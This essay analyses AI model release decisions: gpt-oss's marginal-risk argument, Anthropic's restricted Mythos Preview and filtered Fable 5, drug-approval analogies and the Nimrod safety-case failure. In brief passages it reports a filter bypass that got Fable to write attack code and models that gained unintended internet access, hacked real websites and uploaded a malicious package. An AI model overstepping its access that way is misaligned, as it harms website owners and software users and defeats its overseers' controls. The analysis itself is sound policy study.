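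METR (2025) explains that it advised OpenAI on how to test the model and was not asked to judge the merits of publishing the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It also did not ask about people with more resources than its imagined attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model at great expense for honest reasons and then publish the result for anybody to use. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. At the company's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft but did not change its conclusions.

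METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability in biology. OpenAI said it had fixed internal criteria before testing, but would not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. The criteria matter because o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, was not far below the threshold. It had outperformed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistake in a laboratory procedure. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it reflects real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, which was reasonable because no other test at the time measured the same skill. On the new test of that skill, o3 also fell short of the experts. Still, the argument that gpt-oss is below High because it is below o3 depends on criteria that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI had begun treating another of its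 products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and concluded that it would not. This argument concerns marginal risk and doesn't depend on any claim about absolute risk. Suppose the open models already in circulation cause 100 units of expected harm a year, and one more would raise that to 101 while doing 10 units of good. A developer that withholds its model gives up the 10 units of good but prevents only 1 unit of harm, because would-be attackers can download a rival's model instead.

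Withholding the model might even make matters worse, because honest users would also turn to the rival, whose model may refuse fewer dangerous requests or make more mistakes. The developer's restraint would then be merely symbolic, and the people who would have benefited from its model would lose out. A developer can accept that the existing 100 is intolerable and still be right that withholding its own model would do almost nothing to reduce it.

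The reasoning is valid if equal models are available and would remain available whatever the developer did. It uses those models as a baseline, so the baseline must be stable, properly measured, and one the developer is entitled to rely on.

### A baseline that moves

A rival's bad conduct is an awkward justification for releasing a model, and British safety inspectors do not accept such conduct as a defence. If a rival published its weights in breach of the law or its own promises, a developer that cites the release is treating someone else's violation as permission. The argument would be odder still if the rival had trained its model on the developer's outputs, because the developer would be citing a risk it had helped to create as a reason to add to that risk.

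A closed model is a poorer baseline than an open one because its owner can block dangerous requests or take it offline, while nobody can withdraw an open model. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. That helps place gpt-oss on OpenAI's scale, but it doesn't show that attackers could already get the same help as easily.

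OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1 with web browsing. Partway through the work, two other Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to its internal comparison. It found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss and reported that no open model consistently beat the others. The new models strengthened the case for release within weeks, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

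The measurements have errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same adversarial training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The risk added by gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than it looks, which counts in OpenAI's favour. However, some results had margins of error several points wide, and the researchers compared the models' risk only by test scores, though they acknowledge that ease of use could matter too. A model that runs on one chip is cheaper, and so more available, to both clinics and poisoners than a rival with the same score that needs much more hardware.

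### Ten small steps

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. The same could be true of each release in a long series, even if the small additions together amounted to a substantial advance.

If each developer's release adds 5% to the existing risk, the total grows by 63% after ten releases (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) and more than doubles after fifteen. The increases also get larger in absolute terms, from 5% of the original risk for the first release to 7.8% for the tenth. A test with an error of several percentage points could easily miss each of them.

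A fixed baseline would catch this. If a regulator allowed open models to raise the risk by at most 20% over its level on a given date, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would not. OpenAI's High threshold works somewhat like this, because it measures help to novices against the tools of 2021 rather than the latest rival. Its comparison with other open models has no fixed baseline. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or to Critical, the framework's highest threshold, without any obvious jump. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

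Developers can also cite each other simultaneously. Suppose two companies are about to publish equally capable models, either of which would raise the expected harm from 100 to 120. Each points out that the other will publish anyway and concludes that its own release adds nothing, so neither assessment counts the increase of 20. If they publish one after the other, the first must account for the whole increase and the second for none, which rewards waiting for the other to go first. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they think this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

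A defender of the marginal-risk approach can answer that no single developer controls the series of releases. If one of the ten companies holds back and the others don't, the risk still grows by 55% instead of 63%. This limits what one company can achieve alone, but a reduction of eight percentage points still matters. The reduction would be larger if others also held back, or if later developers had to compare their models with a less dangerous best model. The compounding is also not inevitable. A release that only matches existing models may add almost no risk, and better defences against pandemics or hacking could lower the total. But a developer that relies on either possibility has to give evidence for it, which a comparison of two models' test scores doesn't provide.

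### Benefits need the same baseline

If rivals' models are close substitutes for an attacker, they may be close substitutes for a hospital too. In the earlier example, the new model did 10 units of good and 1 unit of additional harm. If existing open models already provide 9.5 of those 10 units, publishing adds only 0.5 of benefit against 1 of harm, so the release fails the test it seemed to pass when all 10 units were counted.

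In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI compares the dangers of gpt-oss with those of rival open models as well as its own closed ones, but it compares results on reasoning, coding and health only with its own models. The card shows that gpt-oss nearly equals o3 on health questions, but not whether it is any better than the DeepSeek model that a clinic could already have installed. Whether or not it meant to, OpenAI subtracted what rivals offered from the harm but not from the benefit. Anthropic is more careful on this point in its 2026 reports, where it counts only benefits beyond what the industry would provide anyway.

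Gpt-oss probably had some additional benefits. It is cheap to run, and OpenAI did not train it to make its written reasoning look acceptable, so that researchers can study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Nobody quantified these benefits, so they can't be weighed against even a small additional risk.

Meta, which develops the Llama models, addressed benefits more directly in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which assesses a model's benefits alongside its risks. That is better than leaving the benefits to a launch announcement. But Meta's risk thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and a model no longer meets that test once a rival has published an equally capable one. Unless the framework also counts only the benefits unique to a model, it repeats the imbalance in OpenAI's model card.

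### What the written rules allow

OpenAI wrote the argument from rivals into its Preparedness Framework four months before it released gpt-oss. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

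1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It acknowledges the change publicly.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI did not need this clause for gpt-oss, which it had found to be below High. The last condition would prevent two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other indefinitely, since each would have to be more protective than the other. But both could follow a third company that has no such rule, and end up only slightly more protective than the least careful developer. The word "meaningfully" also allows a series of small reductions, each harmless by itself. Anthropic's board must approve a risk report that depends heavily on a marginal argument, a procedural check that OpenAI lacks.

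Under another, less discussed provision, the Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This means rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. A rival's conduct can therefore influence an ordinary approval without the public acknowledgement that the adjustment clause requires. The company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

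OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, requires the company to keep the remaining risk within acceptable levels, with a safety margin, or not deploy the model. Its rules on accepting risk make no allowance for what competitors have done. OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The company could act on that record if it hosted the model, but for an open model the record could only describe in advance how the decision might turn out to be a mistake.

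The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's handling of the most serious risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a forthcoming model, Astra, neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Thirteen months earlier, none of the models in the gpt-oss tests could complete even a simulated break-in unaided.

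OpenAI could put stronger safeguards around Astra because it hosts the model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. If a rival released such a model, the adjustment clause would let OpenAI relax the protections on its hosted models, but the clause could hardly justify an open release in response. Users could strip the safeguards from either open model, so OpenAI's would be no more protective than the rival's.

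## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the cost of withholding

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from everybody else. It could do this because it hosts its models and can choose who uses them, whereas OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss once people had downloaded it. Withholding a useful tool also does harm, so the courts' necessity question applies to the restriction, namely whether a milder one would have protected people nearly as well.

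### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

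Anyone who finds such a flaw can fix it or exploit it. Defenders have to write a fix and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without it. If both sides received the model on the same day, attackers would probably have the advantage until the fixes were installed. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It worried mainly about misuse by people. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from the model's own misaligned actions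 "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a fantastic PR move and says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Some evidence points the other way. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

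Schneier may still be partly right, because Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. But it says they miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse at turning flaws into attacks. If Mythos Preview's main advantage is in attacking, the case for restricting it is stronger, since defenders can do much of their work with models they already have.

### From 50 organisations to everyone

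| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Defensive security work |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the programme to about 200 | New members must first meet security requirements |
| June 9 | Everyone (Fable 5), Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model |
| June 12 | Nobody (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | US export controls |
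| July 1 | Everyone (Fable 5), some US organisations (Mythos 5) | A stricter cybersecurity filter on Fable 5 |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access | Access depends on the applicant's work |

The organisations that joined in June work in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best tools. Vetting that many would be difficult. If each organisation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and nearly 100% with 100,000.

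Anthropic's solution was to sell the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but classifiers check each conversation for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead, and the user is notified. Mythos 5 is for vetted users and runs without some of these classifiers. Security teams get it without the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic keeps the data from both versions for 30 days so its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests. The company continued the split with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

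On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but imprecise at launch. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid competition without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The strictness that made the filters strong also made them block many harmless requests.

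### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

By May 22, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 6,202 flaws in these projects as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious ones in total.

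Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed fixes for 1,596 reports in a larger set of open-source findings, or 6%. Schneier concludes that there is "something fishy" about the data and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic says that publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It attributes the low number of fixes partly to how recent many of its reports were and to maintainers sometimes fixing flaws without announcing it, but concedes that the number also reflects a real problem. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

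A volunteer maintainer who already has more reports than she can handle would have gained little immediately from a better model for finding flaws, though it might have helped her write the fixes. A company with its own engineers could have used it straight away. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. They managed this mostly because they were working on their own code. Companies like these that were outside the Glasswing programme probably lost the most from the restriction.

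### Costs to outsiders, biologists and rivals

Some of the excluded defenders were public bodies, so Anthropic, a single American company, was deciding which governments could use its best tool to examine their systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1, almost two months after the launch, that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access.

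Anthropic was also choosing which businesses got early access. The launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products, and one large bank. Early access lets such firms improve their products or reduce their losses before competitors can. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic had reasons to start with companies whose software billions of people use, and those companies are mostly large already. Nobody has measured whether the programme made them stronger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, which makes this hard for outsiders to check.

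Another restriction affected people who build AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's documentation on measures that make Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. Anthropic says it adopted them because of the worry it raised in February about accelerating less careful developers. Silicon Canals reports that these measures drew sharper criticism than the other filters because they worked silently. They address the acceleration problem that Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations left open, but they also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

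The filters seem to affect ordinary users only slightly. Anthropic says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the user then gets an answer from Opus, which is better than a refusal. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filters catch it, a 5% rate means that 499 innocent sessions also get a weaker answer, which is worthwhile if the attack would have been serious.

The filters affect some users more than the average suggests, though. A novelist may never notice them, but at launch Fable handed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Silicon Canals complained that a model sold as state-of-the-art for science could not explain what a prion is without switching to the weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

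In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these handovers by about 85% in tests. The size of the cut implies that Anthropic later felt able to allow most of the requests the original filter had stopped. Even after the update, Fable was not usable for professional biology research or drug development. If Anthropic's own results are typical, researchers in those fields were missing a lot. With Mythos 5, Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of their work about tenfold, and nine of 14 targets yielded strong drug candidates.

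### Two and a half weeks offline

Despite these broad filters, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. It acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restrictions ended on June 30.

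Anthropic defended Fable by arguing that its marginal risk was small. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. This is a sounder use of the argument than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, because Anthropic compared the models on the disputed task instead of inferring their danger from general test scores. Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it says the Amazon method got only requests of that kind through. Anthropic also objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

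Anthropic considered the method harmless but trained a new filter that blocks it more than 99% of the time. Programmers bear the burden, because Anthropic admits that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The government may have had evidence it did not share, but Fortune (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the two weeks of work were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than closing one gap.

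Evidence of actual misuse is scarce. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said it had received no report of a worrying bypass that led to harm, but Fable had been public for only three days. The clearest harm came from accidents inside the company, which vetting customers does not prevent. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Mowshowitz points to a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents.

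### Whether Anthropic needed to withhold so much

The strongest reason for the restriction was to give defenders a temporary head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months of June. OpenAI's Astra met the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity by September 1, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The head start was valuable only for what defenders fixed before attackers got a similar model, so every defender whom Anthropic admitted late lost some of that short time.

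Anthropic had at least two milder options. It could have admitted more organisations in April, particularly those able to fix their own code. Admitting 200 instead of 50 would have raised the risk of a leak, but Anthropic accepted that risk eight weeks later. It could also have released a heavily filtered version sooner for people who wanted help with tasks unrelated to hacking, such as spreadsheets or novels. Anthropic later used this reasoning to defend Fable's broad biology filter, saying that waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

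Anthropic could not simply have released Fable in April, because it did not yet have filters it trusted. But it doubled the staff working on cybersecurity safeguards only in the month before Fable's launch. Doing so earlier might have shortened the nine weeks between the two launches. Restricting dangerous abilities seems justified for that period, but everything else was restricted partly because of how the company had assigned its staff.

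OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, when it slowed the release of Astra. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards on a model at the Critical threshold even during development, so OpenAI had a written rule to follow as Astra approached that level. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely on its own judgement, since cyberattacks are not among the catastrophic threats in its risk-benefit determinations. A slower release delays defenders as much as attackers unless the company gives defenders access first, as Glasswing does. Mowshowitz criticises both companies on much else, but thinks their decisions about what to release and when seem good so far.

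### Victims of a late approval

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. If they approve a bad drug, patients suffer from it, and if they delay a good one, other patients die who could have lived. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use a structured framework to weigh the two. The FDA's guidance *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) organises the decision under four headings:

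1. How serious is the condition?
2. What treatments already exist, and how good are they?
3. What are the drug's benefits?
4. What are its risks, and how well can doctors and the manufacturer manage them?

Under each heading, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, and then their conclusions and reasons. They then make an overall judgement without having to reduce everything to one number. The first two questions are the reason a side effect that would rule out a headache pill can be acceptable in a drug for an untreatable cancer.

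If Mythos Preview is assessed like a drug, the condition is insecure software, the existing treatments are weaker public models and human experts, and the risk management is the vetting and filters. Anthropic's determinations don't cover the equivalent of existing treatments, which is how well people could manage without each new model. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime may cost the world around $500 billion a year, or about $86 billion in the nine weeks before Fable's launch. Withholding the model cost about $860 million if wider access would have cut that nine-week total by 1%, and saved the same amount if wider access would have raised it by 1%.

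Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict drug approval should be in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* Trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The paper replaces this fixed threshold with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from the probability that a drug works and looks for the threshold with the lowest expected cost. In simplified form, that cost is

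(1 − *p*) × α × *F* + *p* × β × *M*,

where *p* is the probability that the drug works, α the chance of approving it if it doesn't, and β the chance of rejecting it if it does. *F* and *M* are the costs of the two mistakes, which Isakov and colleagues estimated from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For a given size of trial, lowering α raises β.

Suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 good ones, in trials that detect 80% of the good ones at the usual threshold.

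| | 2.5% threshold | 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 25 | 250 |
| Good drugs rejected | 200 | 17 |
| Cost if a wrong rejection is ten times worse | 2,025 | 420 |
| Cost if a wrong approval is ten times worse | 450 | 2,517 |

Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, at roughly 25%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, they put it at a little over 1%, which makes the usual threshold too lenient for it. A single standard of proof therefore leads to deaths both where it is too strict and where it is too lenient.

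By the same reasoning, a developer should demand less proof of safety when delay does great harm, and more when a mistaken release would do great harm. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern. It gave defenders of critical software an unfiltered model early, and was slowest to open up access for biology, where a mistake could start a pandemic. But nobody can estimate α or β for a model's release, because there are no trials in which some randomly chosen societies get the model and others don't.

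The comparison with drugs is also weaker when harm falls on people who did not choose the product. Someone with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug risks her own health for a chance at a longer life, and she can refuse. People who caught an engineered virus could not have refused, and most would have gained little from the model that helped to make it. A higher error rate is easier to defend when the people at risk also stand to gain. For opioids, the FDA also considers the risks to people other than the patient, such as relatives who take the pills.

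However, both releasing and withholding a model can harm third parties who did not consent. If criminals steal a hospital patient's records through a flaw that Mythos Preview would have found, that patient did not choose to do without the model. In cybersecurity, lack of consent is therefore an argument against both careless release and unnecessary delay. It favours caution more clearly in biology, although the future patients of a drug researcher who is blocked from using a model also have no say.

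### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic went further in November by delaying a model it had not yet trained. Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that the time will go mainly to protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. Gangwar reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei added that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against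 misuse improve.

Users keep access to current models but will get the next one later than they otherwise would. In the meantime, they can use a rival's model.

The benefit may be small too. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, so the low estimate probably doesn't reflect opposition to slowing down. A low figure is plausible because other companies are still training their models and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research.

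Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate because a delay can use up much of one company's lead while hardly changing when the industry reaches a given capability. The estimate also doesn't count the value of what Anthropic said it wanted the time for. If better security stops a thief from copying the next model, the six weeks could be worth far more than three days.

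## The Nimrod aircraft and the failure of a safety case

A company that delays a model to make it safer must eventually decide that the model is safe enough. In nuclear power, railways and military aviation, engineers often justify such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, and that the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Regulators, who had previously given companies detailed rules to follow, now set a goal and required each company to show how it would meet it.

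Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Older industries have used safety cases for decades, and a public inquiry examined in detail how the one for the Nimrod aircraft failed.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim about an outcome, such as "this reactor is safe enough to run". The sub-claims below it should together make it true. Each sub-claim depends on further sub-claims or on evidence, such as a test result, and the author has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The author also states the context, which is the conditions under which the argument holds, and the assumptions, which the author accepts without proof. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram.

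A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. Others show that the evidence is unreliable, or that it is sound but doesn't support the claim.

Suppose a company wants to offer a model called Heron to the public on its own website for six months. Heron could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, so the company relies on safeguards. The top claim in its safety case is true only if claims 1, 2 and 3 are. An engineer then reports a defeater. The contractors who rate Heron's answers use a separate platform, where somebody has switched off the filters and the logging.

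| Claim | Support | After the defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the risk that Heron helps in an attack is acceptably low | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | Unsupported |
| 1. Filters stop dangerous help for everyone who can use Heron | Claims 1a and 1b | False |
| 1a. Filters catch 99% of dangerous requests | A trial with requests written by specialists | Stands |
| 1b. Filters run on every route to Heron | The engineers' list of routes | False |
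| 2. Staff notice and ban anyone who gets past the filters | A drill with mock attackers, assuming that the company logs every conversation | Unsupported |
| 3. Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | A security audit | Stands |

The trial of the filters was sound, but it can't support claim 1 while the filters are off. Claim 2 loses its support because staff cannot notice what the company doesn't log. The top claim is now unsupported, though it could still be true, since the contractors may all be harmless. The company could restore the argument by turning on the filters and logging, or by closing the platform.

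Even without a defeater, a long argument is less likely to be true than each of the claims it depends on. If the four bottom claims (1a, 1b, 2 and 3) are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 81%.

### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

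Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire-extinguishing system. The danger had built up over decades. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

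The safety case should have caught this. According to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to prepare and cost over £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

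Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately withheld the scale of this from the ministry at the 2004 handover meetings. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. The ministry's team later graded it "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

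Hazard H73 was on the list, so somebody had thought of the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. An open hazard is in effect a recorded but unanswered defeater, and with 40% of the hazards open, the claim that the Nimrod was safe lacked adequate support. Unlike Anthropic, which had not thought of the gap on its contractor platforms, the Nimrod's assessors needed only to finish assessing the hazards they had already listed.

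They were not worried, because most of them assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire of this kind. By the usual rule of thumb, that record is compatible with a rate of one such fire every 100,000 hours. American regulators' limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, a rate 10,000 times lower. The aircraft had also changed, since it was older and flew more often in war zones, and its fuel leaks had become so familiar that they no longer alarmed anyone. Haddon-Cave said the rupture of a hot-air duct in another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

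There was also pressure to finish and to save money. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners. Within the ministry, the organisation that supported aircraft in service had a target to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a series of reorganisations distracted its staff from safety. A 1998 report had already warned of shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. Delays to the Nimrod's replacement then kept XV230 flying when it would probably have been scrapped otherwise.

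Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible because the assessors didn't have to discover anything new, though it is easier to be sure in hindsight.

### What Haddon-Cave wanted instead

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that engineers would focus on managing dangers instead of assuming the aircraft were safe. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case, with a single register of risks, for as long as it flew. The regulator and the armed services would write the risk cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that none of the operators at the Nimrods' base had helped with the original safety case and very few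 knew it existed.

In that speech he said safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He complained that many military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors checked the paperwork without asking whether the argument was any good. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where they still had work to do.

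In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them, and the military regulator's later manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case". But the manual's chapter on common pitfalls draws on Nimrod, and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix on the review's findings.

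Writing the safety case in-house solves only part of the problem. The Ministry of Defence's own team, not a contractor, graded hazard H73 tolerable. AI developers already write their own safety arguments, with plenty of input from the people who build the models, but those people work for a company that wants to release the models. For AI, Haddon-Cave's demand for a regulator that owns the case therefore matters more than his demand that the case be written in-house.

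### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method invites this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she points out that people can always find such an argument. Someone asked to make one is prone to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes and neglecting evidence against it. In her testimony in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she cites Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

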